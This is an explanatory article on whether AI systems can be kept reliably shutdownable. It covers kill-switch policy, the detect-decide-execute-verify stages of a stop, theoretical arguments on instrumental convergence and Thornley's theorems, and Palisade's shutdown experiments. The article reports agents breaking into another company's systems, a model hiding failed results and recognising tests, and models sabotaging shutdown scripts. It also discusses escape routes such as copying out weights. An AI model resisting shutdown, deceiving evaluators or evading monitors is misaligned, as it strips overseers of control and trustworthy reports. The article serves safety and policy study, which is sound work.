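# Whether AI systems can be kept reliably shutdownable before they are able to resist

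## What it takes to shut down an AI system

Shutting down an AI system means stopping it from running, temporarily or permanently. Companies do this routinely when a test ends, a developer retires an old model or a customer closes an account. Shutdown became a political issue in 2026, when AI models were carrying out long tasks with little supervision. In July of that year, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. By September, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic had suggested mandatory "kill switches", as Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, and a bill before the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Many researchers and politicians who want such measures argue that people must secure the ability to switch off advanced AI before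 AI systems can prevent it.

*Shutdown capability* is the combination of technical means, authority and practised procedure that lets people stop an AI system when they choose to. The term is broader than "kill switch", the name used in the press and in legislation, which suggests a device. A technician who could cut the power but has no permission to do so lacks shutdown capability, as does a chief executive with full authority whose staff have never rehearsed the procedure. *Shutdown resistance* is behaviour by an AI system that prevents, delays or undoes its own shutdown.

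### What is running, and where

A modern AI model is made by training, a long computation in which specialised chips adjust a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs improve. The finished numbers, called the *model weights*, form a file that people can copy like any other. The file does nothing on its own. To get an answer from the model, somebody has to load the weights onto chips and use them to compute a reply, a process called *inference*. A popular model serves many customers at once, so many copies of its weights are running at any moment, mostly in data centres, the large buildings that house servers and their power supply, cooling and network links.

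The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights, and customers send requests to the model over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model and run them on their own machines, and the developer has no direct way to stop them.

An *agent* is a model set up to take a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using accounts. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, describes an agent system as typically consisting of at least one model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them.

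The division between model and scaffolding matters for shutdown. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model only emits a request, and nothing happens until the program that holds the email account acts on it. That program is conventional software, so people can halt it by revoking a credential (a password or digital key), closing an account or severing a connection, whatever text the model produces. On this view, people can stop the system without the model's cooperation, provided the agent cannot alter or get around the controls.

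### Why there is no single plug

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cut-off for an AI system is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable. He called a global cut-off "an almost impossible thing to do". One big switch can turn off every machine in a factory, but powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

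AI systems are hard to shut down partly because engineers deliberately design services to keep running. The online essay *Can't we just unplug it?* explains that software engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious defect. They build in spare capacity so that a service survives the loss of a machine, and they plan for someone pulling out the power supply. Customers want this reliability, but it makes the service harder to shut down. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an emergency shutdown of even a single data centre as cutting both the primary and backup power supplies, which also shuts down any unrelated computing in the same building.

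Divided control also makes AI systems hard to shut down. Perez compares AI agents with older machines. An escalator can have a red button because the hazard is plain to see, anyone present may press it, and stopping is generally safe. Operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a fixed order, because an abrupt halt may release the heat and pressure that the running process holds in check. On a railway, halting one train affects the trains behind it, so drivers and controllers have to coordinate. An agentic AI system can pose all of these difficulties at once. In Perez's analysis, its developer, the business that deploys it and the company that operates the computers can each stop only part of it.

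### Six things people can stop

"Shut it down" can therefore mean at least six different things.

| Target | How people stop it | What can outlast the stop |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's run | End the process and revoke its credentials | Tasks the agent has handed on or scheduled; other runs of the same model |
| One customer's access | Block the account | Everyone else's access |
| A hosted model everywhere | The developer stops serving it | The weights; the developer's other models |
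| A training run | Halt the computation | Versions of the weights saved along the way; earlier models |
| Every stored copy of the weights | Delete the files, or encrypt them and restrict access | Copies in other hands |
| All systems above some size | Governments restrict or power down large data centres | Smaller systems; chips that no authority knows about |

Stopping an AI system at one level does not necessarily stop it at the levels above or below. For example, a copy already loaded onto chips can keep running after someone deletes the file it came from.

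Events in June 2026 show the difference between withdrawing a model and deleting it. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) added that access to all its other models would continue. This stopped the hosted models about as thoroughly as possible, but the weights remained. On 1 July, as Perez recounts, Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 worldwide, after training a filter against the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order. Nobody had asked Anthropic to delete the weights, so the episode was not a failure, but a withdrawal of this kind lasts only as long as the people who control the weights choose not to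 load them again.

Ending a single agent's run can leave much of its activity going. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that the agent may already have delegated work to another agent, scheduled an action for later or launched a program that runs independently. Settings and shared memory that the agent changed can also keep affecting other software. Lu, who works at the Australian research agency CSIRO, proposes "coordinated shutdown", in which the testing environment keeps a record of every task an agent starts or hands on, and the agents cannot edit it. When a stopping condition arises, a controller uses the record to find related work, cancel what is running or pending, disable schedules and revoke access. Some programs may start a task when the agent goes silent, so the controller has to disable those first. Coordinated shutdown works only within the evaluator's own systems,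 so it may not undo the effects if the agent has already changed another organisation's computers or sent information out.

Some commercial tools give operators finer control over how much to shut down. Axios describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account.

Training runs need their own shutdown procedures, since a model in training may have no customers and no account to close. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a separate emergency policy under which a named contact pauses training when a member of the technical staff asks. Longer pauses need more senior approval, and before training resumes the team must present the board with a reasoned case that the risk is tolerable. But halting training does little about a dangerous model that already exists. For this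 reason, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat the capacities to restrict training, inference and "post-training" (further training of a finished model) as separate. They argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to concentrate on restricting inference.

Of the targets on the list, the stored weights are the hardest to be sure about. After the July incident, OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the unreleased model involved, according to Fortune (2026). Deactivation stops the model from running, while encryption and restricted access make it harder to restart. A company can do this only to the copies it holds. Barnett and colleagues expect that if weights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use would be very difficult. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore tell developers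 to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run unmonitored inference.

Halting all AI systems above a certain size would require a measurable threshold, and the measure usually proposed is the amount of computation used to train a model. Authorities would also need to know where the chips are.

### Detection, decision, execution, verification

A stop has four stages, whatever the target. A person or an automated monitor has to *detect* a problem. Someone with authority has to *decide* that the evidence justifies a stop, either at the time or by setting a rule in advance. Operators or their software have to *execute* the stop. Then someone has to *verify* that the activity has ended everywhere. NIST, NSA and CISA divide incident management somewhat differently, with preparation at the start and reporting at the end, but they also include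 a check on containment before any agent resumes work.

The shutdown fails if any one stage fails. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about suspicious activity on 27 June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in became public. The on-call staff investigated and concluded that they did not need to stop the test, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Detection had worked, but the staff's decision, made without knowing what would follow, looks wrong in hindsight.

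An attempted shutdown can fail because the ordinary off-switch no longer works, for instance when other services depend on the system in ways that prevent a safe shutdown. As fallbacks, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) calls for terminating the system through the infrastructure it runs on, isolating it from the network, or revoking its credentials.

Verification gets the least attention in discussions of kill switches. A shutdown control's own report that it worked is weak evidence. Lu proposes that an independent verifier examine evidence that neither the agent nor the control can alter, such as a separately collected record of network traffic. The verifier can check whether a process is still running without understanding what the process was trying to do, which makes the task more manageable. For a whole data centre, inspectors could measure how much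 electricity the building draws. Neither check would find a copy of the weights on a machine that nobody thought to examine.

A shutdown succeeds only if every stage works, so moderately reliable stages produce an unreliable process. If each of the four stages worked 90% of the time and failed independently, the whole process would succeed about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). These numbers are only illustrative, and in practice the stages' failures are not independent. For example, a system that could tamper with its own records would weaken both detection and verification.

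The stages also take time. *Response time* is how long people need to detect a problem, decide to stop the system, carry out the stop and verify that it is complete. It should be compared with the *time to get out of reach*, which is how long a system would need, from its first unauthorised action, to put itself beyond an effective stop. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* sets a related design requirement: for any action that bears on safety, detection and intervention must be faster than the AI system acts. Where they are not, the surrounding controls should slow the system down or hold back its outputs until the overseers catch up. This improves people's chances of stopping the system in time even if they respond no faster, but it makes the system somewhat less useful.

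### Turing's switch and Wiener's warning

The idea of controlling intelligent machines through their power supply is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In "Can Digital Computers Think?", a BBC radio talk of 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined machines that think more intelligently than people. He said we might keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but that even then we should feel humbled as a species. He assumed that the power could be turned off, and did not discuss how anyone would recognise a strategic moment. In another talk from about the same time, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Historians disagree about how much of this was irony.

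Nine years later Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took up the question that Turing had passed over. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people may not understand a machine until long after it has finished its task, when their criticism is useless. If a machine processes incoming data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Its owners have a working switch but lack the information to use it. Wiener compared their position to ataxia, a condition in which patients may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their body.

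A machine can be slow in absolute terms and still act too fast for the people overseeing it to stop it in time. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory set to maximise output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wanted human understanding to keep pace with the machine's performance. He argued that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

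Of the four stages, Turing's remark is about execution, and Wiener's argument is about detection and decision. Growing capability can make all four harder. *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that make any system hard to turn off. Rapid gains in power, and gains that people fail to perceive, defeat detection. Dependence affects the decision, because people whose livelihoods rest on a system have reason to keep it on. Redundancy and a system's ability to defend itself or replicate make a stop harder to execute, and replication also makes it harder to verify. Today's systems have some of these properties to some degree, and developers have commercial reasons to strengthen several of them. The question is whether people can keep all four stages working as the system they may need to stop grows more capable.

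## The argument that shutdown must be secured early

Step by step, the argument for securing shutdown before AI systems can prevent it runs roughly as follows:

1. People can stop present AI systems.
2. An AI system's ability to resist a stop grows with its general capability.
3. At some level of capability, that ability defeats every stop then available.
4. Once a system has passed that level, people cannot impose a new stop on it.
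5. People may not notice when a system passes the level.
6. So the means and the authority to stop AI systems must exist before any system reaches it.

The premises concern whether an AI system could resist shutdown, but the argument has little force unless there is also a real chance that one would. It does not require AI systems to be conscious, malicious, or better than people at everything.

### Who makes the argument

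Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, put a version of this argument to the Liaison Committee, a committee of senior MPs, on 30 November 2026. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs who questioned him, published a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham read from a letter that had arrived the day before from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it did "remain highly uncertain". It was particularly worried about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes that as a tipping point, because people might not fully understand the improvements or be able to guarantee control over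 them.

Burnham proposed four principles. One is "control at every level", meaning that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene. The others are openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and AI that serves the public good. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at that November's summit, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He also acknowledged that the world could not wait until the summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

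None of the four principles mentions shutdown by name. But intervening must sometimes mean stopping a system, and a power to intervene would be of little use if it came after the tipping point. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December, which may show whether the compact would require developers to maintain a working way to shut their systems down.

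An older version of the argument, specifically about shutdown, appears in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, an essay by the campaign group ControlAI that seems to date from 2023. It describes the switch as "a set of safety procedures and protocols", which ControlAI wants companies and governments to have "in place before we start needing them". It also suggests an international version through which leaders could warn one another and shut down every system near a dangerous size. Without such protocols, ControlAI argues, an engineer who notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. ControlAI compares the scheme to the Moscow–Washington hotline, which operators keep ready with hourly test messages, and suggests shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months as a drill.

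The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI, applies this argument mainly to the whole field of AI rather than to individual misbehaving systems. Barnett and colleagues at MIRI want governments to build the capacity for a coordinated halt in advance, covering both the development and the use of dangerous models.

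Some developers now make a similar point about timing. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote of "a closing window to establish durable safeguards" before AI capabilities outpace the institutions that govern them. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, so the essay is also a company's lobbying position, and it asks for rules that would apply only to a few leading laboratories. It also calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. But Lehane's argument for acting early rests on the slowness of institutions, so it does not have to show that any AI system will ever resist shutdown.

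### How well the premises hold

The claim that people can stop present systems is mostly right for models that companies host. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, every customer lost access to them. But nobody reported any resistance, so the episode is poor evidence that people could stop a system that tries to prevent it. The claim is wrong for open-weight models that thousands of people have already downloaded. It is too late to secure a way to stop those models in advance, unless authorities can act on the chips that run them.

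The ability to resist plausibly also grows with general capability, because the two draw on many of the same skills. An agent that can keep a software service running through hardware failures, or find security flaws for a client, already has much of what it would need to keep itself running or get around a control. But resisting takes more than skill. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main alternative view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but dispute that this must give AI systems more power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings. People can limit a system's power by giving it only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible, and monitoring it with simpler and more reliable software. A highly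 capable system with no credentials may be easier to stop than a mediocre one with an administrator's password.

They add that better AI helps the people who oversee AI systems. They call deception by a model "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and say its developers have an advantage because they can examine the model's internal workings.

Developers could, then, break the link between capability and resistance. It is doubtful that they will, because access is what makes a capable agent worth paying for. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from the AI Security Institute's letter that show how quickly AI companies are giving work to agents. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers,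 excluding shares. Agents that do this work presumably need access to some of the systems where companies train and test their models. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the risks of such autonomy to naturally limit how much control is handed over. The rise at Anthropic suggests that this limit, if it exists, is weak inside AI companies, where a failure to stop an agent would matter most.

Forecasts differ on whether AI systems could become capable enough to defeat every available means of stopping them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay relies on a prediction that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance, which would make control much more tractable. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, sees no reason for capabilities to stop at that level. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that exceptional people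 keep surpassing what earlier observers thought was the limit of human ability, and that new tools raise the limit again. It also argues that ordinary computer security works because defenders know whom they can trust and most attackers limit the effort they spend on any one target. Neither assumption holds against a national intelligence service, and the group expects the same of a hostile AI system far more capable than people.

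Even if there is no ceiling, cutting all the power to a building halts whatever is running there, however intelligent it is. To avoid this, a system would have to act earlier, by getting a copy of its weights out, hiding behaviour that would have alarmed people, or becoming so useful that nobody is willing to cut the power. The level in the third premise therefore depends on people's conduct as well as on the model. It would rise if the developer guarded the weights better and if people watched the system more closely and depended on it less.

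The premise that people could never impose a new stop is the weakest as stated. A copy that had escaped its developer would still need chips and electricity, and people would keep looking for it. They might find a way to stop it three months later, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. The premise holds only if the escaped system can interfere with the people building the new stop or gain strength faster than they can build it. Both are conceivable, but a system that evades shutdown once can't necessarily do either.

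The argument does not depend on that premise, though. It requires only that building a way to stop AI systems takes longer than an emergency allows, and there is good evidence for that. In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to pass a kill-switch bill through the US Senate by unanimous consent. One objection, from fellow Republican Rand Paul, blocked it, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). Burnham's target for signing the Manchester Compact is November 2027, almost a year away. No AI system obstructed either effort. Law and diplomacy are slow, and a dangerous agent might need only weeks or days.

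As for noticing, the AI Security Institute's letter contains the most relevant evidence. Faisal reports that when the institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. A test is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model can tell the two apart. The institute also found the model hiding failed results from reviewers. When Astra itself reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before answering. This is worrying for any plan that has AI systems monitor one another. These results show that passing a test is weaker evidence than it used to be, though not that a model has ever concealed how capable it is. The institute warned that monitoring could weaken further just as AI-driven development speeds up.

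The premises support a somewhat narrower conclusion than people usually draw. Shutdown mechanisms take time to build, the time available may be short, and there may be no warning, so there is good reason to start early. But these premises don't settle which mechanism to build or whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

### If resistance comes by degrees

A common objection is that AI systems will not become able to resist shutdown at a single level of capability. One agent might delay a shutdown by an hour, while another might get around one control but fail against the next, or succeed once in twenty attempts. If resistance develops gradually like this, people will see small failures before large ones and can improve their shutdown controls in response. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI research to be automated gradually, rather than a single moment when self-improvement begins.

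The AI Futures Project agrees that the change will be continuous, but replies that continuous growth can still be very fast.

A simple model shows how gradual change can produce deadlines. Its numbers are an illustration and not estimates of anything. A stop succeeds only if the response time is shorter than the time the system needs to get out of reach. Suppose that the time to get out of reach is 60 days now and halves every four months. After *t* months it will be

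60 × 2^(−*t*/4) days.

A response that takes *R* days is fast enough until this figure falls to *R*, which happens after

4 × log₂(60/*R*) months.

| Response time | How long it is fast enough |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 4 months |
| 10 days | about 10 months |
| 5 days | about 14 months |
| 1 day | about 24 months |
| 1 hour | about 42 months |

This model has no threshold, yet any fixed response time eventually becomes too slow. An organisation that needs ten days to respond would have a comfortable margin at the start but none by the eleventh month, even if its procedures stayed just as good. If countries signed a compact after a year, an AI system would by then need only seven and a half days to get out of reach.

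Each halving of the response time gains only one more halving period, here four months. The gain is the same whether the response time falls from ten days to five or from two hours to one, but the effort required is very different. Getting from ten days to five may only require calling the right people sooner. Below an hour, people have little time to deliberate, which is one argument for automatic shutdown, which the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has proposed. The drawback is that false alarms will sometimes trigger an automatic shutdown.

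Better initial security has the same limited effect. If the developer doubles the starting figure to 120 days, every time in the table increases by four months. Changing the rate matters much more. If the figure halves every eight months instead of every four, every time in the table doubles, and a ten-day response stays fast enough for almost 21 months. If it halves every three months, the same response is fast enough for less than eight. Faster responses add to the time available, whereas slower growth in the ability to escape multiplies it. This gives some support to slowing AI development as well as preparing to stop it, and to improving security year after year so that agents gain on it more slowly.

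The halving might stop, either because capabilities level off or because defences start to improve as fast as the systems they contain. The time a system needs to get out of reach would then stay constant, and any response faster than that would keep working. If the halving stopped after a year, at seven and a half days, a five-day response would be fast enough for as long as conditions stayed the same, while a ten-day response would be too slow until somebody improved it. The argument for haste would be much weaker, because people would know what they had to defend against and could build for it, although they would still have had to get through the year of halving first.

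The model overstates the overseers' chances in two ways. It uses a single known number for the time an AI needs to get out of reach, but that time would vary between attempts, and a reliable shutdown has to be faster than the quick attempts as well as the average one. It also assumes that somebody detects the problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, has looked at how far present systems could get, but the four-month halving is purely an assumption.

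### Acting before the facts are in

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a new technology, but they do not yet know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time they do, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

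One side of the dilemma favours securing shutdown early, because businesses that build their operations around AI agents will find it harder each year to do without them, and stopping them will become more disruptive even if no agent resists. The other side is that people who design the stop now may design it for the wrong systems. Senator Paul raised a political version of this objection to the Kennedy bill, saying that Congress needed more facts first and asking whether every search engine or drug-prescription tool would suddenly need a shutdown switch. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues in more detail that the AI industry's division of labour changes quickly, so a law that fixes duties too early can place them on companies that cannot carry them out. For example, a rule written when one company trained, hosted and operated a model might miss a system that four companies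 run between them.

Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can correct later, and a shutdown capability fits that advice fairly well. Building one does not commit anyone to using it, and it preserves a choice that might otherwise disappear. It fits less well once the capability includes standing legal powers, because governments rarely give those up and may use them for purposes nobody intended. Early action therefore looks easiest to defend for measures that would be useful in almost any future, such as recording which agents are running and where, naming people with the authority to stop them, and practising shutdowns regularly. Adopting detailed rules early for particular kinds of model is harder to defend, because the rules may be out of date before anyone needs them.

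### Resilience and institutions first

Other critics would instead put the effort into a broad set of defences against AI risks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, which starts from the view that AI is transformative but that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They call *resilience* the most neglected defence. In the earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe resilience as acting in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. Examples include early-warning systems, duties to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and help for the defenders of computer networks to adopt AI.

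Kapoor and colleagues' strongest argument against relying on shutdown is that it would miss some systems. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, no single developer or government will be able to stop all of them, and hospitals, banks and power companies will have to withstand some misbehaving systems.

But resilience also has a limit, because recovery usually depends on the shock ending. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but it will struggle if the attacker keeps attacking, learns from each attempt and cannot be switched off. A society that relied on resilience alone would be betting that no AI system becomes that persistent.

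In practice the two approaches overlap more than the debate suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of control methods includes two shutdown mechanisms: fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, which halt it automatically when it exceeds a limit. The disagreement is over who should control such mechanisms. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor favour control at the lowest practical level, close to the people using a system, and warn that concentrating powerful AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. A stop that each company keeps for its own agents fits that view better than a global switch does. They also recommend wider releases of open models and a variety of regulators, but concede that both might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

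They also advise policymakers to be more ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. That readiness seems to require some ability to stop systems already in use, so the resilience camp has its own reason to want shutdown secured early, at least as insurance.

How much precaution is justified now depends on how soon AI could take over its own development. The AI Futures Project expected AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years of its essay. Kapoor and colleagues take the prospect seriously but think that most tests of it measure the wrong thing, because they use tasks whose results are easy to check. In their first trial of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the trial with newer models. A run of accepted papers would be a clear sign that the time to prepare was getting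 short, and both camps could agree on that sign beforehand.

### A switch that will not last

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, told CNN in September 2026 that a kill switch for AI systems will not hold up in the long run, according to The News International. The article does not include his reasons, and people can use the remark to support quite different policies.

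If a stop will work only for a limited time, as is true of every response time in the model above, that may be a reason to secure one quickly, because each year of delay uses up some of that time. It may equally be a reason not to depend on a stop at all. Companies that believe they can always switch a system off may build more dangerous systems, and legislators who have passed a kill-switch law may feel that they have dealt with the problem.

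Which reading is better depends on what people do while the switch still works. The AI Futures Project regards control as most useful in the early stages, when AI is near human level, because it gives people time to find something better. A switch that works for two years is valuable if developers have by then learned to build systems that reliably accept correction. If they have only made systems more capable, they will face a harder problem when the switch stops working. Hinton's objection applies less to MIRI's version of the argument, because governments would halt development before any system could resist, so the switch would not have to work against a superior opponent. But governments would have to stop a profitable technology while it still appeared to be under control.

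## Whether AI systems would resist being shut down

An AI system could resist shutdown without fearing death or valuing its own existence. The usual argument is that a system can do nothing more towards its goal once people switch it off, so staying on is useful whatever the goal is. Researchers have debated this argument since at least 2008, and since 2025 they have also debated experiments on working models. In both debates, words such as "goal" and "prefer" describe what a system reliably does, without implying that it feels anything.

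### Chess robots and coffee

The best-known early version of this argument is computer scientist Steve Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008), which held that self-protection is one of several drives to expect in goal-seeking systems of almost any design. His later essay, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), gives the example of a robot built to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot chooses between actions by estimating how many wins each will bring. It can't win any more games if someone unplugs it, so an action that makes unplugging less likely raises the expected number of wins. The robot therefore takes that action, even though nobody programmed it to dislike being off.

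Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, describes a robot that is sent to fetch coffee and disables its own off-switch so that nothing can interfere with the errand. His explanation is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which the Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI* calls one of his best-known quips. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*. Some intermediate aims, such as survival, help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

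That last inference is missing a step. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an aim can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad, a philosopher, with many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Showing that an agent would pursue a useful aim far enough to cause a catastrophe requires a further argument.

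The robots in the thought experiments resist shutdown predictably because each has only one goal. A coffee-fetching robot that also gave weight to its owner's instructions might let the owner switch it off, even though it would then deliver less coffee. How strongly the argument applies to a real system therefore depends on what else training has taught that system to pursue.

### Thornley's theorems

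In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) tries to specify exactly which agents would interfere with an off-switch. He considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Suppose people will press the button with a probability of 50% if the agent leaves it alone and 10% if the agent tries to prevent them. An agent that prefers to keep running can then raise the probability of doing so from 50% to 90% by interfering. Thornley's First Theorem is that any agent meeting six conditions will reliably interfere in such a case. If it instead prefers to be off, it will reliably try to get the button pressed.

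This would do no harm if the agent had no preference between running and being off, but the Second Theorem shows why that is hard to combine with being useful. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it may shut down early or late, having found from zero to five facts in either case. To do its job, it must prefer more facts to fewer among the early futures, and likewise among the late ones. If it ranks an early shutdown with three facts equal to a late shutdown with three, it must prefer a late shutdown with four facts to the early one with three, and an early shutdown with four to the late one with three. Of the 36 ways to pair an early future with a late one, at most six can be ranked equal. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a preference about when it shuts down, and by the First Theorem it may act on that preference.

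Interfering with a shutdown button usually takes time and effort, which might deter an agent. The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent would give up to influence whether the button is pressed. A useful agent has to be patient, meaning willing to give up something now for more later. Suppose our fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and people plan to shut it down after today's work. It will give up all 50 of today's facts to prevent the shutdown and discover 101 tomorrow. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to stay on, or to be shut down if it prefers that.

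An agent that can be relied on not to interfere with its shutdown button must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley therefore goes through the conditions to find which ones a useful agent could violate.

| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Might a real model break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its ranking of two outcomes stays the same when other options are added or removed | Possibly, since models' choices often shift with the way a choice is presented |
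| Transitivity | If it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C | Possibly, but Thornley doubts that this would make it safe to shut down |
| Backward Induction | It thinks at least one step ahead | Unlikely in a capable agent |
| Better Chances | It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it ranks higher | Unlikely in a useful agent |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between outcomes that it ranks level makes no difference to it | Possibly, with the same doubt as for Transitivity |
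| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't matter to the agent whether it interfered with the button, only what happened afterwards | Yes, if developers train it not to interfere |
| Completeness (Second and Third Theorems only) | It can rank any two outcomes, or else counts them as exactly level | Possibly, and Thornley's own proposed solution depends on it |

Thornley also assumes that an agent never picks an option that it ranks lower. But a language model's output is partly random, so the same model in the same situation may stop nineteen times and carry on the twentieth. Experiments therefore report rates of resistance rather than the yes-or-no answers that the theorems give.

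The sixth row of the table is the most natural place to look for a solution, because developers already train models to stop when told. Thornley has two doubts about relying on it. A model might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference its trainers thought of, when there are many others, including misleading arguments, promises and threats. Its aversion to interfering might also be strong enough for every situation in training but too weak when it later meets an unusually good opportunity. Nobody can yet look inside a model and measure how broad or how strong its aversion is.

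Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, answers that the theorems leave out the effect of a person asking the agent to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting but still drop it on command. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone tells it to stop. The request is also evidence, because people who urgently want to halt a system probably have a reason, and an agent that gives any weight to the harm it might do should take that into account. This reply works only if the agent gives some weight to harm or to people's wishes. Thornley doesn't deny that an agent might do so, but does deny that anyone can currently be sure it will.

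Another theorem concerns the goals that training produces. Training rewards a system only in the situations it meets, and many different goals would have earned the same rewards there. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) assumed that a system is equally likely to end up with any of those goals. They considered a new situation in which the system can either shut down or move to states it can revisit indefinitely. For every goal that favours shutting down, there are others that differ only in attaching the shutdown reward to one of the revisitable states. If the system gives enough weight to the future, each of these other goals favours staying on. The more revisitable states there are, the less likely the system is to choose shutdown.

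Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because albino snakes never came up. This seems right about modern language models, which apply much of what they learn from familiar cases to new ones. But experiments are needed to show how well they do this for shutdown.

### Palisade's maths problems

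Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, first reported in 2025 that some models sabotage shutdown. Its researchers Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish extended the work to thirteen models in a paper published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. As Thorstad describes the set-up, each model had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

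OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in between 88% and 95% of runs. Nobody had told them in advance to allow a shutdown, and they had no reason to think it would do anything but interrupt their task. When the user told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs when also told to comply even if shutdown interfered with the task, and in 2% when told that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction".

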